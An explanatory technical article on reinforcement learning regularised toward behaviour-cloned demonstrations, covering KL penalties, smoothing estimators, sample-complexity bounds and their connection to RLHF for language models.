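# Reinforcement learning regularised toward demonstrations, and its link to preference-based alignment

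## What does it mean to regularise reinforcement learning toward demonstrations?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In imitation learning, the agent instead copies recorded behaviour and needs no reward. Demonstration-regularised reinforcement learning combines the two. The agent first learns to imitate an expert, then practises the task itself to improve on the imitation. During practice, its objective includes a penalty that grows as its behaviour departs from what it learned by imitation. This penalty "regularises" the learning in the usual statistical sense, because it is a term added to the objective to keep the solution near a default.

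Reinforcement learning and imitation each have a weakness that the other may repair. Learning by trial and error can take an enormous number of attempts, especially when rewards are rare. An agent that only imitates eventually drifts into situations its expert never met, where its errors compound. Roboticists had combined the two methods for years before Tiapkin and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, worked out how many attempts the combination saves in theory. Developers use much the same scheme to fine-tune language models, with a reward they fit to human judgements.

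### Episodes, policies and values

The theory is about episodic Markov decision processes, in which each episode lasts H steps. At each step the agent is in one of S states, takes one of A actions, and receives a reward that depends on both. The next state is then drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action (hence "Markov"). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The physics of the room determines the transition probabilities, which the thermostat cannot change.

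A policy gives the probability of each action at each step and state. For example, "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise" is a policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects in an episode, averaged over the randomness of the policy and the environment. The agent does not know the transition probabilities at the outset, so it has to play episodes to find a policy of high value. The natural measure of an algorithm is its sample complexity, the number of episodes it needs to do this. More exactly, for a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, an algorithm has sample complexity C if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it stops within C episodes and returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best attainable.

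This definition applies only to the policy that the agent returns at the end, so the agent may perform arbitrarily badly while it learns. That is harmless in a simulator but less so on a real robot. The definition also counts only the agent's own episodes. Demonstrations are counted separately, so we can ask how far one kind of data can replace the other.

### Cloning, then practice

A demonstration records the states and actions, but not the rewards, of one episode in which an expert acted. The expert's policy is unknown and may be stochastic. It need not be optimal, though Tiapkin and colleagues assume that its value is close to optimal. The first stage of the method is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to select, from a class of policies, the one that makes the recorded actions most probable.

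With finitely many states, cloning the expert only requires counting. If the demonstrations pass through a state n times at a given step, and the expert took a certain action k of those times, the clone in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* takes that action with probability (k + 1)/(n + A), where A is the number of actions. For example, if there are two actions and the expert took the first in all of eight visits, the clone takes the first with probability 9/10 and the second with probability 1/10. In a state that no demonstration reached, it picks uniformly at random. The added 1 keeps every probability above zero, which the method requires.

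The second stage needs a measure of distance between policies. For two probability distributions p and q over the same actions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) ),

the average, over actions drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. With p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1) it comes to 0.51; with the two exchanged, to 0.37. The trajectory KL between two policies is the sum of these divergences over the H steps, averaged over episodes that the first policy plays. Practice then aims at the highest regularised value:

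regularised value = value − λ × trajectory KL(learner ‖ reference).

The reference policy is the clone, which stays fixed throughout, and λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence. The agent returns the resulting policy as its solution to the original problem, which has no penalty. Tiapkin and colleagues remark that their argument would work with any fixed policy in place of the clone, provided that some near-optimal policy is close enough to that fixed policy in trajectory KL.

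### The solution for a single choice

What the penalty does is easiest to see in an episode of one step. Let q(a) be the reference probability of action a and r(a) its reward. The task is to choose probabilities p(a), summing to 1, that maximise

Σ p(a) r(a) − λ Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) ).

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, give the derivation in full. At the maximum, a little extra probability must be worth the same on every action, for otherwise moving some from one action to another would raise the total. The worth of extra probability on action a is the derivative of the objective, r(a) − λ ln( p(a)/q(a) ) − λ. Setting this equal to a constant and solving for p(a) gives

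p(a) = q(a) exp( r(a)/λ ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one times an exponential in the reward. Because the objective is strictly concave, there is no other maximum.

The clone above has reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the first action earns 0 and the second earns 1, then the expert always took the worse action. The odds of choosing the better action start at 1 to 9, and the formula multiplies them by exp(1/λ).

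| λ | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the second action | KL from the reference | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.28 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 0.86 | 1.58 | 0.46 |

At λ = 4 the agent stays close to the clone, even though there is no uncertainty about which action is better. At λ = 0.25 it takes the second action most of the time, unlike the clone. At λ = 1 it takes the second action with probability 0.23. Always taking that action would give a divergence from the clone of ln 10, about 2.30, and so a regularised value of −1.30, which is worse than the 0.1 from leaving the clone unchanged. Brown and colleagues' derivation also shows that any policy falls short of the best regularised value by exactly λ times its KL divergence to the optimal policy, which is 1.46 for always taking the second action.

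Adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so a value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference as a prior, the exponential of the reward as evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. λ then sets how much a unit of reward counts as evidence against the expert.

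The formula also implies that p(a) is zero whenever q(a) is zero, however large the reward. If every q(a) is positive, every p(a) stays positive too, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this property to argue that the penalty prevents collapse onto a single action. The same paper splits the penalty into two parts: minus the KL divergence equals the entropy of p (a measure of how spread out it is) plus the average of ln q(a) under p. Where the clone is uniform, as in states that no demonstration reached, the second part is constant, so the penalty only mildly encourages random choices and carries no information about the expert.

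In a longer episode, the same formula holds in every state, with r(a) replaced by the action value Q(a), which is the immediate reward plus the regularised value of everything that follows. Q is computed backwards from the last step, and the value of a state is λ ln Σ q(a) exp( Q(a)/λ ). For small λ this is close to the highest available Q(a), and for large λ it approaches the average Q(a) under the reference. Q includes future penalties for departing from the reference, which lower the value of an action that leads to states where acting well requires a large departure.

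### Which policy comes first

The method uses KL divergence in both directions. Cloning uses KL(expert ‖ clone), averaged over the expert's episodes. Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations minimises this quantity on the sample, and Tiapkin and colleagues prove that its trajectory version shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The reinforcement learning stage penalises KL(learner ‖ clone), averaged over the learner's episodes. Most authors call the divergence forward KL when the fixed distribution comes first and reverse KL when the policy in training does. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that the usual penalty in reinforcement learning on language models is also reverse KL.

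The order of the two distributions determines which differences make the divergence large. If an expert takes some action one time in ten and the clone never does, the forward divergence is infinite, because the sum contains the logarithm of 0.1 divided by zero. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, states the general result. If the clone instead takes one time in ten an action that the expert never takes, the divergence is only ln(1/0.9), about 0.105. Cloning therefore penalises leaving out an expert's action much more than adding a new one. The penalty toward a reference reverses this, so a learner can narrow its range of actions more easily than it can add new ones. The divergence is 0.105 if the learner drops an action that the reference takes one time in ten, but infinite if it takes an action that the reference never takes.

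*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) proposes using a forward KL in the practice stage instead, together with an entropy bonus, so that a language model can reach answers that the reference would never produce. There is, however, a practical reason for the usual choice of reverse KL. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that estimating it requires samples from the learner, which practice generates anyway, whereas estimating the forward KL requires samples from the reference.

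The KL divergence also depends on whose episodes it is averaged over. A small KL(expert ‖ clone) doesn't guarantee that the clone is accurate in states the expert seldom visits. The learner's penalty is averaged over the states the learner visits, which may well include these. In those states, the penalty keeps the learner close to a clone that may imitate the expert poorly.

The two directions of KL are still compatible, because the clone is the second argument in both. If the learner played exactly as the expert does, its penalty would be λ times KL(expert ‖ clone), which cloning keeps small. A learner that maximises regularised value therefore cannot fall below the expert's value by more than that penalty. A small KL(clone ‖ expert) would not provide this guarantee. For example, a clone that never takes an action the expert takes one time in ten can have a KL(clone ‖ expert) of just 0.105,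 yet a learner that imitated the expert would incur an infinite penalty.

### Other uses of demonstrations

A fixed reference policy is one of three main ways of bringing demonstrations into reinforcement learning that Tiapkin and colleagues distinguish. Another is to give the demonstrations to an off-policy learner, that is, one that can learn from episodes which some other policy played, and to add a supervised loss. The best-known example is the Atari-playing system that Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) describe in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. It estimates action values with a neural network and trains on a store of past experience from which it never deletes the demonstrations. Its supervised loss is

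max over a of [ Q(s, a) + margin(a) ] − Q(s, expert's action),

where the margin is zero for the expert's action and positive for the others. The loss vanishes only when the expert's action has a higher estimated value than every alternative by at least the margin.

Hester and colleagues add the margin loss because demonstrations cover a narrow part of the game, leaving most actions in most states with no data behind their estimates. Ordinary Q-learning updates each estimate toward the highest value in the next state, so it would select these unsupported estimates and spread them to other states. The margin loss applies only to demonstration data, even after practice begins, so it doesn't directly push the learner toward the expert's behaviour in states that only the learner has visited. Their demonstrations also include the expert's rewards, which the definition above leaves out.

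The remaining approach turns demonstrations into an auxiliary reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, and the agent then maximises the sum of the task reward and this inferred reward. Tiapkin and colleagues concede that the boundary with their own method is not strict. The KL penalty is equivalent to an extra reward at each step, −λ ln(learner's probability / clone's probability) for the action taken. This reward is unusual because it changes whenever the learner's own policy does.

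### Rewards from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same scheme to tasks whose reward nobody can write down. In the standard recipe for language models, developers first train a model on example responses (supervised fine-tuning), which is behaviour cloning applied to text. They then collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and use them to fit a reward model, which scores responses. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximise its score minus a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, usually the supervised one. States are partial texts, and actions are tokens, the word fragments that the model emits one at a time. Brown and colleagues note that the divergences summed over tokens equal the divergence between whole responses, provided that later tokens count as much as earlier ones.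 In practice, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score usually arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty is applied at each token. The textbook's reason for the penalty is that a policy that maximised the score alone might exploit the reward model's errors, which is a separate concern from saving episodes.

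## How close does a cloned policy come to its expert?

Theories of imitation usually judge a clone by how much less reward it earns than the expert. A clone used as a reference policy has to meet a stricter standard. Suppose an expert takes some valuable action one time in a hundred and the clone never takes it. The clone loses only a hundredth of the action's value, but using it as a reference rules out the action for the learner too, and KL(expert ‖ clone) is infinite. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore bound the trajectory KL from expert to clone, then use that bound to derive one on the lost reward.

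### Adding one to every count

The obvious way to clone an expert with finitely many states is to copy the observed action frequencies, but the divergence is infinite if the demonstrations miss an action that the expert sometimes takes. Suppose the demonstrations pass through a state eight times at a given step, and the expert takes the three available actions 7, 1 and 0 times. The clone then takes them with probabilities 7/8, 1/8 and 0. If the expert's true probability of taking the third action is one in twenty, there is about a two-thirds chance that it will not appear in eight visits.

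The smoothed rule, (k + 1)/(n + A), gives 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11 instead. If the expert's true probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the divergence from expert to clone is 0.0175. In a state that is absent from the demonstrations, the clone gives every action equal probability, so the divergence from any expert to the clone is at most ln A, which is 1.10 here.

*Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) traces the add-one rule to Laplace, who proposed it for two outcomes. The rule gives the Bayesian prediction under a prior that treats all probability distributions as equally likely. *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* (2023) groups it with other estimators that add a constant to every count, including a well-known one that adds 1/2. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* derives the rule from maximum likelihood with an extra term, the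 sum of ln(1/probability) over all actions, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary demonstration of each action.

Smoothing makes the clone diverge from the expert, by an amount that is easiest to calculate when the expert is deterministic. After n visits to a state, the clone takes the expert's action with probability (n + 1)/(n + A), so the divergence is ln((n + A)/(n + 1)), or roughly (A − 1)/n. With three actions (A = 3), the divergence is 0.20 after 8 visits and 0.02 after 98. For a stochastic expert, sampling error adds a term of the same order.

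A rough calculation gives the error for a whole episode. If the expert reaches a state with probability μ at a given step, N demonstrations visit it about Nμ times at that step, so the divergence there is about A/(Nμ). The trajectory KL weights this divergence by μ. Rare states are therefore harder to learn but matter less, and the two effects cancel, so each state contributes about A/N. Summing over S states and H steps gives a total of about SAH/N.

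### The guarantee

The theorem confirms this estimate up to logarithms. For N ≥ A, Tiapkin and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

trajectory KL(expert ‖ clone) ≤ [ 6SAH ln(2e⁴N) ln(12HN²/δ) + 18AH ] / N.

The bound's constants and logarithmic factors are large. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, SAH/N is 0.8, but the bound is about 1,800. A policy that chose actions uniformly at random would have a trajectory KL of at most 20 ln 4, or 27.7. The bound falls below 27.7 only with about 1.2 million demonstrations or more. It is therefore much more useful for showing how the error scales with N, S, A and H than for estimating how many demonstrations a particular task needs.

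The demonstrations must be independent episodes of one fixed expert. The expert need not perform well for the clone to approach it, and in the finite case it can be any policy. For other policy classes, the general theorem makes two further assumptions. First, the class must not be too rich. The number of policies needed to approximate every member to within ε must grow only as a power of 1/ε, and every policy in the class must give each action probability at least γ, for some γ > 0. Second, the class must contain a slightly randomised version of the expert, which acts uniformly at random with a small probability κ.

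Linear decision processes are the main example. In these, a known vector of d features describes each state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. The number of states may be infinite. Tiapkin and colleagues assume a softmax expert, whose probability for an action is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. They rule out an expert that always takes the action with the highest weighted sum, because a tiny error in the weights could change its action completely. A softmax expert can still be close to optimal if its weights are large, and the bound grows only logarithmically with their size. The trajectory KL is then of order dH/N, with d in place of SA. Smoothing adds 18AH/N, which is no longer negligible when there are many more actions than features.

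### Why the error falls as 1/N

An average of N random quantities typically differs from its true mean by order 1/√N. The faster rate here comes from a property of the log ratio of the expert's probabilities to the clone's, whose mean is the KL divergence. The average of this log ratio over the demonstrations cannot be much above zero, because the clone was chosen to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The KL divergence therefore cannot be much larger than the gap between that average and the mean.

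Bernstein's inequality bounds this gap by a term proportional to the square root of the variance over N, plus a smaller term of order 1/N. Apart from small corrections for smoothing, the variance of the log ratio is in turn at most ln(e²/γ) times the KL divergence itself. This is the Bernstein condition. As the clone approaches the expert, the log ratio becomes less noisy, and the comparison between them more precise. Writing x for the divergence at one step, the proof arrives at

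x ≤ a√x + b,

where a² and b are both of order 1/N, up to logarithms. Since a√x is at most (a² + x)/2, it follows that x ≤ a² + 2b, which is again of order 1/N. The proof does this separately for each step of the episode, so it makes no difference that the steps within one demonstration depend on each other. Summing over steps gives the factor H.

In general, no other method of estimating the expert can do much better. Tiapkin and colleagues construct a process in which the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, so the expert's action in one state gives no information about its action in another. Once N exceeds about 3,800 times SAH, for every estimator there is some expert for which the average trajectory KL is at least SAH/(128N ln(e²/γ)). The experts in this construction are stochastic. If we knew in advance that the expert was deterministic, we could copy each observed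 action with certainty and choose uniformly only in unseen states. The average trajectory KL would then be at most SH ln A/(eN), which grows only logarithmically with the number of actions.

*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) adds a bound on the opposite divergence, KL(clone ‖ expert). As the number of visits to a state grows, this bound falls at a similar rate. The derivation assumes that the uniform policy has a limited divergence from the expert, which is false if there is any action the expert never takes.

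### From divergence to lost reward

The trajectory KL equals the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole episodes. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with divergence x differ by at most √(x/2) in the probability of any event. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, an episode's total reward is at most H, so the clone's expected total reward is at most H√(KL/2) below the expert's. Substituting SAH/N for the KL gives a gap of order √(SAH³/N).

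As Tiapkin and colleagues note, this rate is disappointing, because an agent that played N episodes itself and observed the rewards would have a similar guarantee without any expert. For a deterministic expert they obtain SAH²/N instead, so halving the error takes twice as many demonstrations rather than four times as many.

The difference comes from how much a small divergence can hide. Suppose that an expert chooses between two actions by a fair coin, and a clone takes the first with probability 0.6. The divergence is only 0.02, although the clone's probabilities are off by 0.1. If the expert always takes the first action, a divergence of 0.02 allows the clone to deviate only 2% of the time. Near a random expert the divergence grows with the square of the error, and near a deterministic one it grows in proportion to it. A refined version of Pinsker's inequality covers both cases:

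lost reward ≤ √(4V × KL) + 5H × KL.

V measures how much an action's value under the clone varies with the expert's random choice, summed over the steps of the expert's episodes. If the expert is deterministic, V is zero and only the second term remains. V is also small if the expert randomises only between actions of nearly equal value.

### Do the clone's errors compound?

The older account, from Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), starts from a clone's rate of mistakes. Supervised learning assumes that the data seen in use will resemble the training data, but a clone's own actions determine which states it meets. One mistake can take it to a state that no demonstration covers, where it makes more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell concluded that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon H.

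Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a simple version of the argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε at each step and, after its first error, earns nothing for the rest of the episode. With ε = 0.01, it loses 0.53 of a possible 10 points in an episode of 10 steps, and 37 of a possible 100 in an episode of 100 steps. The loss in an episode of H steps is at most about εH², and never more than H.

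This shows that a clone with a given error rate may do badly, but not that N demonstrations must leave it with that error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues note that cloning solves Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example perfectly after a single demonstration. They also prove that for any learning method, there is a process and a deterministic expert for which the average loss is at least of order SH²/N. This limit holds even if the learner can play N episodes and ask the expert what to do in each state it visits, because it still doesn't know what the expert would do in unvisited states or where any action there leads. Plain cloning achieves the same order for deterministic experts, so querying the expert cannot improve the order of the worst-case loss.

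Knowing the transition probabilities does help. When the expert is deterministic, Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for known transitions copies the expert in some of the states it has seen. In other states, it chooses actions that make its state distribution resemble the expert's. Its loss is at most of order SH^1.5/N.

For random experts, the same paper proves a loss of order SH² ln N/N. This shrinks faster than the rate above because it is an average over possible sets of demonstrations. Suppose an expert flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. A clone that copies the frequencies in 100 demonstrations will typically be off by about 0.05 in either direction. It gets less reward than the expert as often as it gets more, so its average loss is zero, but with any single set of demonstrations there is a substantial risk of a loss around 0.05. Foster, Block and Misra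 (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that in the worst case a loss of order 1/√N occurs with probability at least 1/8, whatever the method, so the slower rate for random experts is not due to a weakness of Pinsker's inequality.

Foster and colleagues also show that much of the dependence on the horizon comes from having to learn a different policy for every step. They compare the clone and a deterministic expert over whole episodes. If both choose an action at every step but only one policy's actions are carried out, it makes no difference which policy's are used until the two first disagree. The probability that they disagree at some point is therefore the same in the clone's episodes as in the expert's, so training the clone to match the expert in the expert's episodes also limits disagreement in its own. If they never disagree during an episode, the clone earns the same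 reward as the expert. Otherwise, it loses at most R, the largest possible total reward.

Cloning by maximum likelihood makes the probability of disagreement at most of order ln|Π|/N, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class, so the loss is at most of order R ln|Π|/N. With rewards up to 1 at every step, R equals H, and this bound is linear in H as long as the class does not grow with the horizon. That condition holds when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as in a neural network that receives the state as input. If every step has its own table of actions, ln|Π| is HS ln A, and the bound is again quadratic in H.

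The results for lost reward, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step and most logarithms left out, are:

| Analysis | Deterministic expert | Random expert | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues | SH²/N | SH²/N | On average |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | SAH²/N | √(SAH³/N) | With high probability |
| Foster and colleagues | H ln\|Π\|/N | H√(ln\|Π\|/N) | With high probability |

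Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training neural networks to imitate other networks of the same architecture. They rescaled the rewards so that their range was the same at every horizon. The loss did not grow with the horizon in a simulated walking task or the Atari game BeamRider, but it did in a task of closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert, which has to be more complex to handle longer sequences. A measure of the size of the expert's weights did rise with sequence length.

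These bounds cannot simply replace the KL bound for a reference policy, because Foster and colleagues measure the clone's error by squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√p − √q)² over outcomes. This distance is never larger than the KL divergence, which can be infinite (*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, 2026). In the example of an expert who takes a valuable action one time in a hundred, a clone that never takes it has a squared Hellinger distance of only 0.01 from the expert. The clone imitates well by this measure but is useless as a reference for learning that action.

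### Experts outside the class, and continuous actions

The cloning guarantees above all assume that the policy class contains the expert, or something very close to it. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and study the factor by which the clone's error can exceed that of the best policy in the class. With the usual log loss, this factor grows with the sequence length H. A more robust version of the loss keeps it roughly proportional to H, and no objective of the same type can do better. Some methods avoid the growth in principle, but they find a trade-off between statistical accuracy and computation. Errors therefore compound again when the model cannot represent its expert, which is hard to rule out when the expert is a person.

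The results so far also assume a finite number of actions, but a robot's controls are often continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even in apparently benign control problems with simple experts. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid this in general. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can prevent it. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) reports from earlier work that, with continuous actions, log loss is inadequate when the expert is deterministic. The KL guarantee therefore does not apply to such robots unless the setting is changed, for example by dividing the controls into finitely many actions.

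Language models have discrete actions, but the trajectory KL adds up over what may be thousands of tokens. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that a starting model can be useful well before this sum is small. Further training needs the model to give enough probability to good responses, which the paper calls coverage. The main result is that maximum likelihood improves coverage faster than it improves the log loss, and without the log loss's dependence on sequence length. A reference policy may therefore not need a small KL divergence from the expert, provided that good responses are already likely enough for the learner to find.

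## Why can a KL penalty make learning faster, and where does the gain end?

Once cloning has fixed the reference policy, the learner plays episodes to find a policy with high regularised value. For ordinary value, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best grows as 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many episodes. For regularised value, the number can grow as 1/(λε), in which case halving ε takes only twice as many. Learning can be faster because the penalty changes how much value the learner loses when an estimate is wrong.

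### The cost of a wrong estimate

In a single choice, a policy falls short of the best regularised value by λ times its KL divergence to the optimal policy. The same is true of whole episodes:

shortfall = λ × trajectory KL(learner ‖ regularised optimum).

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, preprint, November 2026) gives a short proof of the identity and credits it to earlier work. By the single-choice result, if all later play is optimal, using the learner's action probabilities in a state instead of the optimal ones lowers the regularised objective by λ times the KL divergence between the two. The total reduction is the sum of these amounts over the states that the learner's own episodes pass through.

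Suppose two actions are equally good and equally likely under the reference, λ = 1, and the learner's estimates wrongly favour the first action by 0.1. The exponential formula then gives the first action a probability of 0.525 instead of 0.5. The divergence between these two policies is about 0.00125, and so is the loss. An error of 0.2 would quadruple the loss to about 0.005.

A learner without a penalty takes whichever action looks better. If one of two actions is better by 0.1, and an error of slightly more than 0.1 reverses their order, this greedy learner loses the full 0.1. With the same error and λ = 1, the regularised learner loses only about 0.00125 of regularised value. This is partly because it had less to lose, as even the regularised optimum takes the better action only 52.5% of the time.

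The advantage shrinks as λ does. Suppose now that one of the two actions is better by 0.1, but the data do not show which, so the learner takes each half the time. Its loss of regularised value is λ ln cosh(0.05/λ), which for errors well below λ is close to the error squared over 8λ:

| λ | Loss | 0.1²/(8λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.1 | 0.0120 | 0.0125 |
| 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.125 |
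| 0.001 | 0.049 | 1.25 |

At λ = 0.001 the penalty has almost no effect. The loss is close to 0.05, the average loss from choosing at random, with equal probability, between two actions that differ by 0.1.

For any number of actions and any reference probabilities, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* bounds the loss by x²/(2λ), where x is the largest error in any action's estimated value. In the first example, the actions have errors of 0.05 in opposite directions, and the bound again gives 0.00125. To keep the loss below 0.001, a greedy learner may need errors as small as 0.001, but with λ = 1, errors of about 0.045 are enough. Because the squared error of an average of n noisy observations falls as 1/n, reaching the larger error takes about 2,000 times fewer observations.

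### Exploring with a penalty: UCBVI-Ent+

In a long episode, the learner also has to collect the right observations, because its own actions determine which states it sees. Tiapkin and colleagues propose doing this with UCBVI-Ent+, a form of value iteration with upper confidence bounds. The rewards are given in its formulas, so it needs to learn only the transition probabilities.

Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and computes an upper and a lower estimate of every action value. Both rely on the transition frequencies observed so far. The upper estimate adds a bonus at each step and the lower one subtracts it:

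bonus = H √(2β/n).

Here n is the number of times the learner has taken that action in that state at that step, and β = ln(2SAH/δ) + S ln(e(1 + n)) allows for chance variation. The algorithm also keeps every estimate between 0 and H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true regularised action values lie between the two estimates in every state throughout learning. These intervals are wide. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and δ = 0.05, the bonus alone exceeds H, the largest possible reward, until n reaches about 1,700.

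The algorithm then plans as though the upper estimates were true. Its optimistic policy weights each action by its reference probability times the exponential of (upper estimate divided by λ). Actions with few observations get large bonuses, so the policy tries them more often than their observed results alone would justify.

Following the optimistic policy is not quite enough, because the x in x²/(2λ) is the largest error over all the actions in a state. These include actions the policy hardly ever takes, and the intervals between their upper and lower estimates could stay wide. The algorithm therefore adds one exploratory step in most episodes. It draws a whole number between 0 and H at random. If the number is 0, it follows the optimistic policy throughout. Otherwise, it follows that policy except at the step with the chosen number, where it takes the action with the widest interval.

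The algorithm decides when to stop by computing a bound G on the shortfall of the current optimistic policy. In each state, G is the square of the widest interval, divided by 2λ, plus the average G at the next step. G also includes a small inflation factor and a second bonus, of order H²β/n, to allow for errors in the transition frequencies. When G at the start of the episode is at most ε, the algorithm stops and returns the optimistic policy, without any exploratory step.

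The number of episodes follows from adding up G over all of them. In each episode, G is at most of order H⁴/λ times the sum, over steps, of β/n for the state and action visited. The first visit to a given state and action contributes about β, the second β/2, the third β/3, and so on, so their total grows only logarithmically. There are SAH combinations of state, action and step, which puts the sum of all the G's at about H⁵SAβ/λ. Every episode before the last has G above ε, so there can be at most about H⁵SAβ/(λε) of them. Since β is itself of order S, Tiapkin and colleagues arrive at a sample complexity of

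H⁵S²A/(λε)

episodes, up to logarithms. The leading constant in their proof is above 14,000, so the formula is a guide to scaling only. The proof also requires λ ≤ H. The second bonus in G does not shrink as λ grows, so beyond that point a stronger penalty no longer lowers the bound.

Their companion algorithm, LSVI-UCB-Ent, handles linear decision processes. It fits the action values by least squares on the d features and gives a large bonus to actions whose features point in directions the data rarely cover. Its rate is H⁵d²/(λε), which Tiapkin and colleagues describe as the first fast rate for exploration in regularised problems of this kind.

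Under these rates, a given λ and ε require the same number of episodes whether the reference imitates an expert or acts at random, so a good clone can reduce that number only by making a larger λ acceptable. UCBVI-Ent, an earlier algorithm from many of the same authors, had a sample complexity of order 1/ε² that a larger λ did not reduce, so it gained nothing from demonstrations. RL-Explore-Ent, another of their earlier algorithms, had a fast rate and could have benefited, but that rate has higher powers of S and H, and the algorithm is hard to extend beyond finitely many states.

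### How fast can it get?

The fifth power of H in these bounds might reflect a real difficulty or only a loose proof. Liu answers this question in a simpler setting, where the learner doesn't need to explore because a simulator samples a next state for any state and action the learner chooses. There are K state-action pairs, and the rewards are known. Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step instead of the process ending after a fixed number of steps, and H now stands for 1/(1 − γ) rather than the episode length.

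Liu's method is about as simple as it could be. It draws the same number of next states for every pair, treats the observed frequencies as the true transition probabilities, and solves the resulting regularised problem exactly. Up to logarithms, the number of transitions it needs is

KH³/(ε max(ε, λ)),

plus a start-up cost of order KH. If λ is below ε, this is KH³/ε², the known rate for learning without any penalty. If λ is above ε, it is KH³/(λε), which is smaller by a factor of λ/ε. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the saving is a hundredfold. According to Liu, the best earlier guarantee for this setting was the smaller of KH³/ε² and KH⁵/(λε), so the penalty brought a provable gain only when λ exceeded H²ε. For H = 40, that is 1,600 times the tolerance.

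The improvement in H comes from bounding the squared errors over a whole trajectory instead of step by step. Liu writes the total estimation error along a trajectory as a sum of uncorrelated parts, whose variances add up to order H³/N for N samples per state-action pair. The relevant squared errors, summed over the trajectory, cannot exceed that order. A simpler proof would count the worst squared error in the action values, also of order H³/N, at each of about H steps, giving H⁴/N. This overestimates the total because the errors at successive states all come from the same mistakes in the estimated transition frequencies, so they cannot all be at their worst.

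Liu also proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, even if it chooses each query after seeing the results of all earlier ones. The hard case is a choice between two actions, each leading to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step until the process leaves it. The chance of leaving is about 1/H per step, but differs slightly between the two states. After N samples per pair, a learner cannot reliably detect a difference in these chances smaller than about 1/√(HN). A difference of that size changes the value by about H² times as much, or √(H³/N). As in the table above, the learner then faces two actions of different value and cannot tell which is better. The loss is of order H³/(λN) when the difference in value is well below λ, and of order √(H³/N) when it is well above λ.

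The lower bound applies when ε is at most of order min(H, H²/λ). Some such restriction is unavoidable because the reference policy is always within H³/(8λ) of the regularised optimum, so when the penalty is strong enough, it already meets the tolerance without any learning. For λ larger than about H, the right rate is still unknown for tolerances between about H²/λ and H³/λ.

Liu simulated this hard case with H = 40, four values of λ, and N from 100 to 30 million. The loss fell as 1/√N at first and then as 1/N, and always stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the smaller of √(H³/N) and H³/(λN). In the fast regime, with H between 20 and 320, the loss for a given number of samples grew as H to the power 3.02.

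Liu attributes the third power to repeated visits to the same state and action, because one error in the estimated transition probabilities counts on every visit. When Liu replaced each looping state with a chain of distinct states, the growth fell to a power of 2.06. The episodic setting has no such repeats because every step has its own transition probabilities, but counting each step's states separately multiplies K by the number of steps. The worst case can also be far from typical, since on small, randomly generated decision processes the constant that governs the loss was several orders of magnitude below H³/λ.

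These results do not tighten the bound for UCBVI-Ent+, which has to reach a state before it can learn about it. Liu calls learning by direct interaction the natural next case and reports that the analogous rate for it is still a conjecture.

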